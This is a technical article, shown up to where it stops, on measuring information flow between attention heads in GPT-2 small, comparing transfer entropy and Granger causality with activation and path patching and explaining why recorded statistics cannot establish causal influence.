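# Testing information flow between attention heads: transfer entropy, Granger causality and patching

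## Attention heads and how one can pass information to another

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information from one position in a text to another. Even a small model has more than a hundred of them, arranged in successive layers, and heads in late layers often depend on the output of heads in early layers. To explain how a model reaches an answer, researchers need to know which heads affect which. Some methods record the heads' activity while the model runs and score how well one head's activity predicts another's. Transfer entropy and Granger causality, statistics that neuroscientists and economists apply to time series, work this way. Other methods, such as activation patching and path patching, change a head's output and measure the effect. Judging either kind of method requires knowing something about what a head does and how one head can affect another.

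### The model and the task

Attention heads are parts of transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. One run from input tokens to logits is called a forward pass.

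GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. It is very small by present standards, so testing all 144 heads one at a time takes little compute. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it performs a task they called indirect object identification, or IOI. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the next token should be "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The prompts came from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, so the findings do not depend on the particular words in this example.

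The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one:

$$\text{logit difference} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Because a difference of logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The probability of the right name averaged only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference compares only the two names, so it doesn't change if an experiment makes both names more likely by raising the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount.

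### The residual stream

At the start of a forward pass, the model turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small) by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. Each layer then reads from these vectors and adds something to each one. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing of its own.

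A layer has two parts. The attention heads come first and move information between positions. A feed-forward network follows and transforms the vector at each position separately. At position $i$, the vector that enters layer $\ell$ is therefore

$$x_i = \text{token}_i + \text{position}_i + \sum_{c \,\text{before layer}\, \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $\Delta_c(i)$ is whatever component $c$, a head or a feed-forward network, has added at that position. This sum is exact, as Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, stresses, so a researcher can split the input of any head into contributions from identifiable earlier components. One complication is that the model rescales the vector before each layer reads it. A large contribution from one component thus slightly shrinks the share of all the others.

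*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. If one head affects another, the effect has to travel through it.

### What a head reads and writes

Each head has four matrices of learned numbers. Three of them read from the residual stream, and each of these three turns a vector of 768 numbers into a shorter one of 64:

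$$q_i = W_Q x_i \qquad k_j = W_K x_j \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The query at position $i$ determines what sort of position the head will draw on, the key at position $j$ determines how well that position fits, and the value at $j$ is the content on offer there. The head compares the query with the key at its own position and at every earlier one:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}} \qquad \text{for } j \le i$$

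A function called softmax converts these scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, and its fourth matrix turns the result back into 768 numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream at position $i$:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

If a head's query at the final "to" of the sample prompt matches the key at "Mary" much better than any other key, nearly all of the attention weight falls on "Mary". The value from "Mary" then enters the residual stream at "to", where the model is about to predict the next token. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what gets moved. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two operations are completely separable.

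### Three routes from a sender to a receiver

Suppose head A, the sender, is in an earlier layer than head B, the receiver. B's input is a sum, and A's output is one of its terms. B multiplies this sum by three separate matrices to compute its queries, keys and values, so A's output can affect any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call these routes Q-, K- and V-composition. Below, "connection" means one such route from one sender to one receiver.

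A can change what B matches by changing B's queries. To do this, A must write at the position where B produces its output. For example, if A adds a signal at the final "to" that John has already occurred twice, B's query there can then match names other than John.

Head A can affect head B through B's keys by changing how well a position matches B's query, and it can do this at any position B can attend to. The best-known case is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text contains "Mary Smith" and, much later, "Mary" again. At "Smith", an early head writes that the preceding token was "Mary". The key at "Smith" then matches an induction head's query at the second "Mary", and the induction head copies "Smith" as the likely next token.

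Through the value route, A changes the content that B carries but not B's attention. If A moves information from "Mary" to "store" and B then moves it from "store" to "to", the two act like a single head that moves it from "Mary" to "to". Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

The algebra shows how the first two routes combine. Write $x_i = r_i + a_i$, where $a_i$ is A's contribution at position $i$ and $r_i$ is everything else. Leaving out the rescaling and the division by $\sqrt{64}$, B's score for the pair of positions $i$ and $j$ expands into four terms, with $M = W_Q^\top W_K$:

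$$(r_i + a_i)^\top M (r_j + a_j) = r_i^\top M r_j + r_i^\top M a_j + a_i^\top M r_j + a_i^\top M a_j$$

The first term does not involve A. The second carries A's effect through the keys, the third carries it through the queries, and the last involves A on both the key and query sides. Wang proves that the operator behind the last term is zero whenever the operator behind the second or third term is zero, so the last term does not count as a fourth route.

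The softmax step makes the query and key routes harder to follow than the value route. With B's attention weights held fixed, B's output changes in proportion to any change in the values. The effect of changing a score depends on all the other scores, because the weights must add up to one. So the same change from A may shift B's attention from one name to the other in one prompt and barely move it in the next.

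GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier-layer head and a later-layer head. The earlier head can pass information through the later head's query, key or value input, which gives 28,512 possible connections. Not all of them are likely to matter, because each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the 768-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads can easily avoid significant interaction by using different parts. Wang and colleagues showed by path patching that the model uses all three routes on IOI prompts.

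### Layer order fixes the direction of influence

Within one forward pass, a head can influence only heads in later layers. A head in layer 7 reads a sum that includes the outputs of layer 3, but layer 3 has finished before layer 7 begins. Heads in the same layer cannot influence each other because they all read the same input, and the model adds their outputs to the stream only afterwards. A head can also read only its own position and earlier ones, so nothing at "store" can affect anything at "Mary", which comes earlier.

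Together, the two rules mean that when the model processes a late token, its early layers cannot use what its late layers computed at earlier tokens, even if those results are already in memory. The results become available only when the computation reaches the same depth. The blog post *information flow in transformers* explains this for readers outside the field. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a head may therefore have to compute for itself something that the model also computes at a layer too late for the head to read. Two heads can thus hold the same information even though neither got it from the other.

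Researchers studying two brain regions or two economic series often need data to find out which drives the other. In a transformer, the architecture already determines which of two heads, if either, can influence the other. Researchers still have to find out which of the 28,512 possible connections the model uses on a given kind of text, whether the sender's output enters through the receiver's queries, keys or values, and what the connection does.

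Text generation is the exception. A program picks the next token from the model's probabilities and appends it to the prompt, and the new token enters the next pass at the bottom layer. A head in the last layer can therefore affect heads in the first layer at the next position, but only by influencing which token is picked. The IOI experiments avoid this feedback because they stop at the logits of a single pass, but anyone who computes statistics over generated text has to account for it.

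### Where the variation comes from

A chatbot often gives different answers to the same question, mostly because the program draws each next token at random after the forward pass. Some differences persist even without random drawing. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering study of these differences by Thinking Machines, found that the forward pass is "run-to-run deterministic". The differences arise mainly because a server processes varying numbers of requests together, which changes the order of some additions and hence the rounding. A researcher who runs a model alone with a fixed batch size can avoid them.

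Each head's output is a fixed function of the prompt. If GPT-2 small is run a thousand times on the sentence about Mary and John, each head gives the same output every time, so there is no variation between runs to correlate. Any statistic that relates two heads has to use variation across prompts or across positions within a prompt. That variation rarely affects only the sending head. Replacing "John" with "Peter" changes the input to the whole network, and heads A and B may both respond to it without any connection between them.

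### Prediction, influence and effect on the answer

A statement that information flows from head A to head B can mean any of three things:

1. A's activity predicts B's activity.
2. Changing A's output changes B.
3. That change in B alters the model's answer.

One head's output can predict another's without influencing it. Wang and colleagues identified two heads in GPT-2 small, 9.6 and 9.9 (heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, with both counts starting from zero), that attend to the right name at the final "to" of IOI prompts and copy it. Both outputs change with the right name, so across many prompts one should predict the other very well. But neither head can influence the other, because both are in layer 9.

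The second can also hold without the third. A may change what B writes at "store", but no later component that affects the prediction reads it there. Or the change in B may raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, which leaves the logit difference unchanged.

Recordings alone can support the first claim. Testing the other two directly requires an intervention, in which the experimenter sets some quantity in the model to a chosen value and lets the rest of the forward pass run from there. Because the model is deterministic, the experimenter can run one prompt with and without the change and attribute any difference beyond rounding error to the change. Franco and Crovella, in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, use the same idea to define communication between components. They look for the smallest set of earlier components whose writes to a certain part of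 the residual stream, if removed together, would have stopped a head from attending where it did.

A head's attention weights do not reliably show what information the model uses. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts experiments from 2019 in which very different attention patterns gave identical predictions. A blog post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* (2026), describes a toy transformer trained to look up one bit in a memory at a given address. Flipping the bit at that address changed the output to match about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5% of the time. The model was clearly reading the right cell, but for most addresses the attention weights at the last step were hardly concentrated there.

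Intervening on the input by flipping the bit shows what the model as a whole depends on. It cannot show which head passed the bit to which, because a new input can alter every head at once. To test that, the experimenter has to keep the prompt fixed and change the output of one head.

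## Computing transfer entropy and Granger causality for attention heads

One forward pass produces the output of every head, so a researcher who records a thousand prompts has data on all 28,512 connections in GPT-2 small. Testing the same connections by intervention would take many thousands of further passes. Granger causality and transfer entropy need only the recordings, so they are useful for a quick first look. Both measure how much a source's past helps to predict a target, beyond what the target's own past predicts. To apply them to heads, researchers have to decide what "past" means inside a forward pass, and they have made very different choices.

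### The two definitions

The economist Clive Granger put his version in terms of linear regression in 1969. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the values of a source A and a target B at time $t$. An analyst fits two regressions to B. One uses only B's own last $p$ values, and the other adds the last $p$ values of A:

$$b_t = c + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \alpha_k b_{t-k} + e_t$$

$$b_t = c' + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \alpha'_k b_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \beta_k a_{t-k} + e'_t$$

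Granger causality from A to B is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances:

$$F_{A \to B} = \ln \frac{\operatorname{var}(e_t)}{\operatorname{var}(e'_t)}$$

If A's past doesn't improve the prediction, the variances are equal and $F$ is zero. $F$ can't be negative, because an extra predictor never makes a least-squares fit worse on the data it was fitted to.

Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, replaces prediction error with uncertainty. The entropy $H$ of a variable is the average uncertainty about its value. For a fair coin it is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once something else is known. With $a^-$ and $b^-$ for the past values of A and B, transfer entropy is

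$$T_{A \to B} = H(b_t \mid b^-) - H(b_t \mid b^-, a^-)$$

This difference is a conditional mutual information, the information that $a^-$ and $b_t$ share once $b^-$ is known. The definition doesn't assume the relation between them is linear or has any other particular form.

For Gaussian variables the two measures are the same up to a factor of two, as Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance: $H = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)$. Putting the two error variances into the definition of transfer entropy and subtracting cancels the constants and leaves

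$$T_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\operatorname{var}(e_t)}{\operatorname{var}(e'_t)} = \frac{1}{2} F_{A \to B}$$

Suppose predicting B from its own past gives an error variance of 1.00, and adding A's past lowers this to 0.64. Then $F = \ln(1.00/0.64) = 0.446$, and the transfer entropy is half of that, 0.223 nats. Dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts this to 0.32 bits.

Without the Gaussian assumption, a nonzero Granger causality still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, as Barnett and colleagues note, but transfer entropy can be nonzero when Granger causality is zero. For example, if B rises whenever A moves away from its average in either direction, a straight line through the data can be flat, which gives $F = 0$ even though A is informative about B. Gaussian data cannot contain this kind of relation, so *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) concludes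 that nonlinear extensions of Granger causality add nothing for Gaussian data. Attention weights fit the Gaussian assumption less well, because they lie between zero and one, and a head that either finds its target or doesn't will produce two clusters of values instead of a bell curve.

Both scores fall when A's last value is correlated with B's past, even if A acts on B just as strongly, so neither measures the strength of that effect. Suppose that A's last value contributes 0.36 to the variance of B and that noise contributes 0.64. If A's last value is uncorrelated with B's past, adding it lowers the error variance from 1.00 to 0.64, as in the example above. If its correlation with B's last value is 0.9, only 19% of the 0.36 cannot already be predicted from B's past. The error variance then falls from 0.708 to 0.64, and $F$ is 0.102 instead of 0.446. The coefficient that links A to B is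 the same in both cases. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) analyses this reduction and carries the analysis over from one measure to the other. A ranking of heads by either score will therefore tend to put a connection lower if the sender's output resembles the receiver's past.

### What stands for time

Brains and economies have a natural time axis. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* that time in a transformer can be interpreted in several ways. Researchers have used layers, token positions, generation steps and the order of training examples as the time axis.

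If layers are treated as time steps, the sender's output comes before the receiver's because the sender is in an earlier layer. This matches the order of computation exactly. But each head belongs to one layer and produces one output per position, so it has no time series across layers. The samples have to come from different prompts or positions, and the analysis becomes an ordinary regression of a later head's output on an earlier head's.

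Token positions give every head a series, with one value per token. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) extends this view to the whole transformer, treating it as a nonlinear vector autoregression over tokens, the same family of models as Granger's regressions. For pairs of heads, though, the standard formulas miss influence within a single position because they start from the source's value at $t-1$. A receiver in layer 9, for example, can use what a sender in layer 3 wrote at the same position $t$, and the query route works only at that position.

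Economists exclude same-time values because a correlation within one month does not show which series moved first. For heads in different layers, layer order settles the direction. The definition of transfer entropy in *TREET* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2024) therefore suits heads better, because it includes the source's present value as well as its past. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) also includes effects within a token, which it fits separately from effects of earlier tokens, but it relates learned concepts at one layer, not heads.

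The keys and values do carry information from earlier positions, but often from far back. In the sample IOI prompt, the final "to" comes 12 tokens after "Mary". A regression with one lag only includes the previous token, and the lag needed would be different in another sentence template. Both measures also assume that the relation between A and B is the same at every step. The name-copying heads of the IOI task copy the name at the final "to", so averaging over all 14 tokens would dilute the relation at that position with the relations at the other 13.

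Generation steps are token positions in text the model writes. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded heads over 100-token responses to prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a consoling dialogue. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a delay of one step to follow heads while models worked through mathematics problems. In generated text, a later layer can affect an earlier one at subsequent steps through the choice of each next token, so a positive score in that direction may be genuine.

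The time series can also run across inputs. In *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024) calculated transfer entropy between neighbouring layers of small image and data classifiers during training. In their simple networks, each training example supplied one entry in the series. They reduced each neuron's activation to one or zero, with a threshold at the 95th percentile, and found that transfer entropy fell as training went on. This method can describe how a network changes while it learns, but it has little use for a finished model run on unrelated prompts in random order, because the activations on one prompt carry no information about the activations on the next.

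### One number for each head

Most formulas for transfer entropy take a single number at each position, but a head in GPT-2 small writes 768. Urbina-Rodriguez et al. and Zhang et al. both use the length (L2 norm) of the weighted average of the value vectors, before the output matrix is applied. Zhang et al. then rescale each head's series to zero mean and unit variance so that heads with large outputs don't dominate.

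The norm measures the size of a head's output but not its direction. Suppose a head writes a vector for "Mary" in half of the prompts and an equally long vector for "John" in the other half. Its norm never changes, so every score based on the norm is zero, although the head's output may contain the answer. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the norm a simplification that cannot capture the full content of a head's output, but defend it as good enough for large-scale patterns. That defence doesn't cover testing whether one particular head passes information to another.

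A projection keeps some of the content by recording how far the head's output points along a direction the researcher chooses in the residual stream. For IOI, a natural choice is the direction that raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". A name-copying head has a positive value on some prompts and a negative value on others. The direction has to change with the names in the prompt, and the researcher must already have a hypothesis about what the head transmits. The output of a head that writes "John has occurred twice" might have no component along the Mary-minus-John direction.

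A head's largest attention weight is easy to record and shows whether the head has concentrated on one token, but not which token or what values the head moved. If a sender affects the receiver only through the receiver's values, the receiver's attention weights do not change, so a test that summarizes the receiver by its largest weight cannot detect the effect.

Analysts can also keep the whole vector, though this makes the estimation problem much larger. They extend Granger causality to vectors by replacing the error variance with the determinant of the error covariance matrix, and Barnett and colleagues proved that the factor of two still holds.

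### What counts as the receiver's past

Both measures differ from plain correlation by including a term for the target's own past. If B tends to repeat itself, a source that merely resembles B's earlier values adds nothing to the prediction of B's next value. Attention heads have no obvious counterpart to this term.

Mechanistic Validity, a website that documents methods for checking explanations of neural networks, has published formulas that use layers as time. In Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality*, the activation of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is $A_j^{\ell}$, and head $i$ Granger-causes head $j$ if

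$$\operatorname{Var}(A_j^{\ell+k} \mid A_j^{\ell+k-1}) > \operatorname{Var}(A_j^{\ell+k} \mid A_j^{\ell+k-1}, A_i^{\ell})$$

For a receiver 9.9, this makes head 8.9 the receiver's past. But the two heads have separate matrices and share only a number, which is arbitrary. GPT-2 small adds up the outputs of the 12 heads in a layer, so swapping the labels of heads 8.2 and 8.9, along with their matrices, changes none of the model's computations. The swap would still change the Granger score for 9.9, because a different head would now be treated as its past. The score therefore depends on arbitrary labels and cannot be a property of the model.

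The receiver's outputs at earlier tokens come from the same unit, but they can't affect its later outputs within a forward pass. Because of layer order, nothing head 9.9 writes at one token can reach 9.9 at the next, so any resemblance between its successive outputs comes from the text and from lower layers. Transfer entropy assumes that each unit influences its own future, or is "self-causal", as *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (Sun, Taylor and Bollt, 2014) points out. Attention heads break this assumption on any fixed prompt.

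The receiver's complete input can't stand in for its past either, because it already includes the sender's output and fully determines the receiver's output. A more sensible baseline would be the residual stream at the receiver's position just before the sender's layer. The score would then measure how much information the sender's output adds about the receiver beyond what that stream already contains. But this baseline has 768 numbers, and a researcher would need a large sample to control for all of them.

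The simplest choice is to omit the past term. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) fits ordinary regressions that predict one head's activations from those of another head in the same or an earlier layer. During training, the strongest links shifted from pairs in different layers to pairs within one layer, where heads cannot directly influence each other. Without a past term, the score only measures how well one head predicts another, and it is clearer to describe it that way.

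### Conditioning on other heads

A score for a pair of heads can be high because the sender acts through some third head, or because both depend on the same source. Adding the third variable to both regressions, or to both conditional entropies, gives a conditional version of either measure. Sun and colleagues make this general with a quantity they call causation entropy. For a source $j$, a target $i$ and any set $K$ of other variables, it is

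$$C_{j \to i \mid K} = H(x^{i}_{t+1} \mid x^{K}_{t}) - H(x^{i}_{t+1} \mid x^{K}_{t}, x^{j}_{t})$$

This is transfer entropy with one lag if $K$ contains only the target. An empty $K$ suits attention heads better because it requires no past values.

One of their examples, a tree of Gaussian variables, shows how conditioning can remove a false link. Variable 1 feeds variables 2 and 3, and variable 2 feeds variable 4. Suppose each link takes one time step and each variable has its own noise with variance 1. Variable 3 has no path to variable 4, but their formula gives a transfer entropy from 3 to 4 of $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(6/5)$, or 0.09 nats, because 2 and 3 both carry the signal from 1. The transfer entropy for the true link from 2 to 4 is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3$, or 0.55 nats. Conditioning on variable 2 reduces the transfer entropy from 3 to 4 to exactly zero.

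Conditioning can also raise a score. If a target is the sum of two independent coin flips, each scored zero or one, knowing one flip gives half a bit of information about the sum, but a whole bit if the other flip is already known. So the unconditional score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the conditional one.

It might seem safest to condition on everything. Sun and colleagues tested that approach on simulated networks with 200 samples and about ten inputs per variable, and it became extremely inaccurate once the number of variables passed the number of samples. Their alternative, optimal causation entropy or oCSE, builds a small conditioning set in two stages. Translated to heads, it would work like this:

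1. Start with an empty set. Score every earlier head for what it tells about the receiver, and add the best one to the set.
2. Score the remaining heads again, given the heads already in the set, and add the best. Continue until no head adds a significant amount.
3. Go back through the set and remove any head that adds nothing once the others are known.

In the simulations, this method kept missed links and false links close to zero as the networks grew. Pairwise transfer entropy, tested with 200 variables and 2,000 samples, produced more false links as the variables' influence on one another grew relative to the noise.

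Sun and colleagues proved that the procedure finds exactly the direct inputs, given perfect estimates and several assumptions. The rules must stay the same over time, the present state must contain everything relevant to the next, and every direct input must have a detectable effect whatever else is known. Feed-forward networks and token vectors also write to the residual stream, so they would have to be candidates too.

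The last assumption excludes cases like "exclusive or", where the target is 1 if two coin flips differ and 0 if they agree. Neither flip alone carries information about the target, but the two together determine it, so the first stage of the search would stop immediately with an empty set. Sun and colleagues regard such cases as rare because they require probabilities of exactly one half. Attention experiments may be closer to this case than most data are, because a head's score depends on a comparison between two signals, the query and the key, and experimenters often balance their prompts so that each name or position is equally common.

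### Estimates, bias and null tests

With finite data, an estimate of either measure comes out above zero even if the source carries no information about the target. For Granger causality, the average bias in large samples is roughly the number of added coefficients divided by the number of samples. With one number per head, one lag and 1,000 samples, this is 0.001, which is negligible. With 64 numbers per head, there are $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ added coefficients, so even 10,000 samples would give an average score of about 0.41 between unrelated heads, nearly as large as the 0.446 in the worked example. Neighbouring tokens in a text are also not independent, so 10,000 tokens can amount to far fewer independent samples.

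Transfer entropy is harder to estimate without assuming Gaussian data. According to Barnett and colleagues, dividing the values into bins and counting often fails to converge on the right answer. Methods based on kernels or nearest neighbours do better but, as Luxembourg and colleagues explain, face a trade-off between bias and variance. Their estimator trains two small transformers. One estimates how predictable the target is from its own past, and the other estimates how predictable it is when the source is added. The difference between the two estimates gives the transfer entropy. This method can handle high-dimensional data, but each network's estimate is a lower bound that depends on how well the network has trained. If the network without the source trains worse than the other, the difference overstates the transfer entropy.

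To decide whether a score is larger than chance would produce, analysts compare it with scores from data in which the source is unrelated to the target. Under this null hypothesis, Granger causality has a known chi-squared distribution in large samples. In 2009 Barnett and colleagues knew of no such general result for transfer entropy, but *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio* (2012) linked it to log-likelihood ratios, which have a large-sample theory.

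A permutation test needs no such theory. Sun and colleagues shuffle only the source's values in time and recompute the score. They do this 100 or 1,000 times and accept the link if the original score exceeds, say, 99% of the shuffled ones. Shuffling tokens within a text is too crude for heads, because many heads behave differently at the beginning of a text than at the end, and shuffling removes this trend. Two unrelated heads could then pass the test just because they share one. Pairing the sender's recording from one prompt with the receiver's recording from another prompt of the same form preserves such trends and breaks only the link between the two heads.

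The threshold also has to account for the number of tests. At the 99% level, GPT-2 small's 9,504 pairs of heads would yield about 95 false links if no head were related to any other. Keeping the chance of any false link to 5% requires a threshold of about one in 190,000 for each pair, and measuring that threshold needs at least that many shuffles.

Another safeguard is stability selection, in which the analyst computes the links in many random resamples of the prompts and keeps only those that recur in most of them. This removes links that depend on a few unusual prompts. It does not correct a bias present in every resample, and it keeps real correlations that do not reflect influence.

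### Published recipes for transformers

The two studies of generation steps do not compute transfer entropy itself. For each pair of heads they start from the information that both heads' present values give about both heads' next values:

$$I(a_t, b_t;\; a_{t+1}, b_{t+1})$$

This quantity contains the transfer entropy in each direction, along with the information each head carries about its own future. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues divide it into 16 parts and use two: information that both heads carry separately and continue to carry separately, and information that is available only from the two heads together and remains so. Zhang and colleagues use the same two parts, and both groups average each head's scores over all its partners. The averages rank heads but have no direction, so they cannot identify a connection from a sender to a receiver.

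In the University of Central Florida dissertation *Examining Information Flows Within Transformer Models Using Transfer Entropy*, Barham (2025) uses transfer entropy, a method borrowed from neuroscience, to map information flows between the components of a transformer. Barham presents the method as a way to explain models that are too complex for older techniques, and defends transfer entropy against its critics.

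Mechanistic Validity gives the most explicit instructions. Its *C03 — Transfer Entropy* subtracts two conditional entropies, with layers as time, and controls for the target's "own earlier state", which raises the same problem as the Granger formula. Its *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* avoids the arbitrary labels by dropping that term and controlling for all other components that could influence the receiver. In its *C02 — Conditional Mutual Information*, the second variable is the model's output on the task, so that recipe measures a head's relation to the answer, not to another head.

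The sample command for A07 runs on 40 prompts, but a receiver in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 108 earlier heads. If each prompt supplies one sample and each head one number, a linear regression on the 107 heads other than the sender fits all 40 samples perfectly. This leaves no error for the sender to reduce, so the score is undefined. The recipe adds stability selection, but this makes the shortage worse because a random resample of 40 prompts contains only about 25 different ones. A user would need many more prompts, several positions per prompt or a smaller conditioning set.

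The same script, oCSE, appears under several of these recipes with conflicting descriptions. In the A07 recipe, it estimates conditional mutual information from recorded activations, which is an observational statistic. In the C03 recipe, it measures how perturbations of one component spread to later ones, which requires an intervention. Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* adds two more definitions. One is the squared gradient of the target with respect to the source, multiplied by the source's variance, and the other is the share of variance that a regression explains. None of these is the two-stage search of Sun and colleagues, which has the same abbreviation.

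The choice can reverse the result for a pair of heads. For the name-copying heads 9.6 and 9.9, a regression of one on the other may explain much of the variance, but the gradient between them is zero because they are in the same layer. Anyone who reports a score from this tool has to check the code to see which quantity it computed.

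## Why these measures do not establish causation

The name-copying heads 9.6 and 9.9 predict each other although neither can affect the other, and using more prompts and a better estimator would not lower the score between them. Recordings alone cannot establish influence because different mechanisms can produce exactly the same probability distribution, as Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on finding causes in time series.

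### Three small networks

We can compare each score with the true effect in small networks whose wiring is known. Below, A is the sender, B is the receiver and C is another signal in the model. Each sample comes from a different prompt, so A and B have no past to control for, and the score is the mutual information between them, with or without conditioning on C. The true effect is the change in B when an experimenter overwrites A and leaves everything else alone.

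Suppose that A and B both respond to C, each with some independent variation of its own:

$$A = C + U \qquad B = C + V$$

C has variance 1, and U and V each have variance 0.25. A and B therefore have variance 1.25, and their covariance is the variance of C, which is 1. Their correlation is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. If all the variables are Gaussian, the information they share is

$$I(A;B) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.8^2) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.36 = 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

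Regressing B on A lowers the error variance from 1.25 to 0.45. But setting A to another value does not change B, which is still $C + V$. Conditioning on C correctly reduces the score to zero here, because only U and V still vary and they are independent.

Conditioning has the opposite result when one unit copies another. Let C be a fair bit, let A copy C, and let B copy A:

$$A = C \qquad B = A$$

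A and B always agree, so they share 1 bit of information. C determines A, so once C is known, A adds no information about B. The score given C is therefore 0, even though flipping A always flips B.

Finally, let A and C be independent fair bits and let B be their "exclusive or", which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree:

$$B = A \oplus C$$

B is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A is, so A and B share 0 bits. Given C, however, A determines B completely, so the score is 1 bit. As before, flipping A flips B every time.

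| Network | Score | Score given C | Effect on B of changing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common input | 0.51 nats | 0 | none |
| Copying | 1 bit | 0 | B always flips |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 bit | B always flips |

In both the common-input and copying networks, the score is positive and conditioning on C removes it. But A has no influence on B in the first network and completely controls it in the second, so the two scores together cannot show whether A influences B. No other statistic computed from the recordings would help in every case. If B copied C directly instead of copying A, all three bits would still agree on every prompt and the recordings would be identical, but flipping A would no longer affect B. Layer order cannot distinguish these two cases either, because A and C both come before B.

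Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, constructed a similar pair of systems from time series. In the first system, each of two series copies the other's last value. In the second, each series inverts its own last value and the two never interact. If the series start from opposite values, both systems keep alternating between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Transfer entropy is zero in both, because each series is perfectly predictable from its own past. Changing a value in one series would affect the other series only in the first system.

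The exclusive-or network shows why conditioning on C is not the same as subtracting C's influence. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, explain the difference by splitting the information that A and C carry about B into parts. Redundant information $R$ is available from either of them, unique information $U_A$ only from A, and synergistic information $S$ only from the two together. Then

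$$I(A;B) = R + U_A \qquad I(A;B \mid C) = U_A + S$$

Conditioning removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. The whole bit is redundant in the copying network, so it disappears, but synergistic in the exclusive-or network, so it appears only after conditioning. Conditional scores can also count the same information twice. In the exclusive-or network, A's score given C and C's score given A are each 1 bit, although B has only 1 bit of uncertainty to explain.

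The zero for exclusive-or also depends on the choice of prompts. If C is 1 on 80% of prompts and A remains fair, A alone gives 0.28 bits about B, even though B follows the same rule. *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy* (2024) compares such cases and shows that A gives more information about B the further C is from a fair bit. Experiments can also miss A's effect on B if they compare only averages. With a fair C, B is 1 on half of the prompts whether A is set to 0 or 1 on all of them. The effect is visible only when the experimenter compares the same prompt with and without the change.

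Recordings can also miss a dependence if the situation that would reveal it never arises. In another of Ay and Polani's networks, two units copy the same bit, and a third outputs 1 if they disagree. They never disagree, so the third unit always outputs 0 and shares no information with any other unit. Overwriting either copy with the opposite value would change that output to 1. A component that responds only when two heads disagree could seem inactive on ordinary prompts for the same reason.

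### Shared inputs and indirect routes in a transformer

Attention heads almost always have common input, because they all read the residual stream. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) call common input the dominant artifact in their setting. They recorded the length of each head's output at every token of a text sample (100,000 tokens for GPT-2 small). To reduce the artifact, they removed the part of each head's series that the length of the residual-stream vector could predict, then correlated the heads with one another.

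This correction controls for only one number per token, the length of the stream vector, but that vector has 768 components. Its length, like that of a head's output, may be the same for "Mary" as for "John". If it is, controlling for it removes none of the common input.

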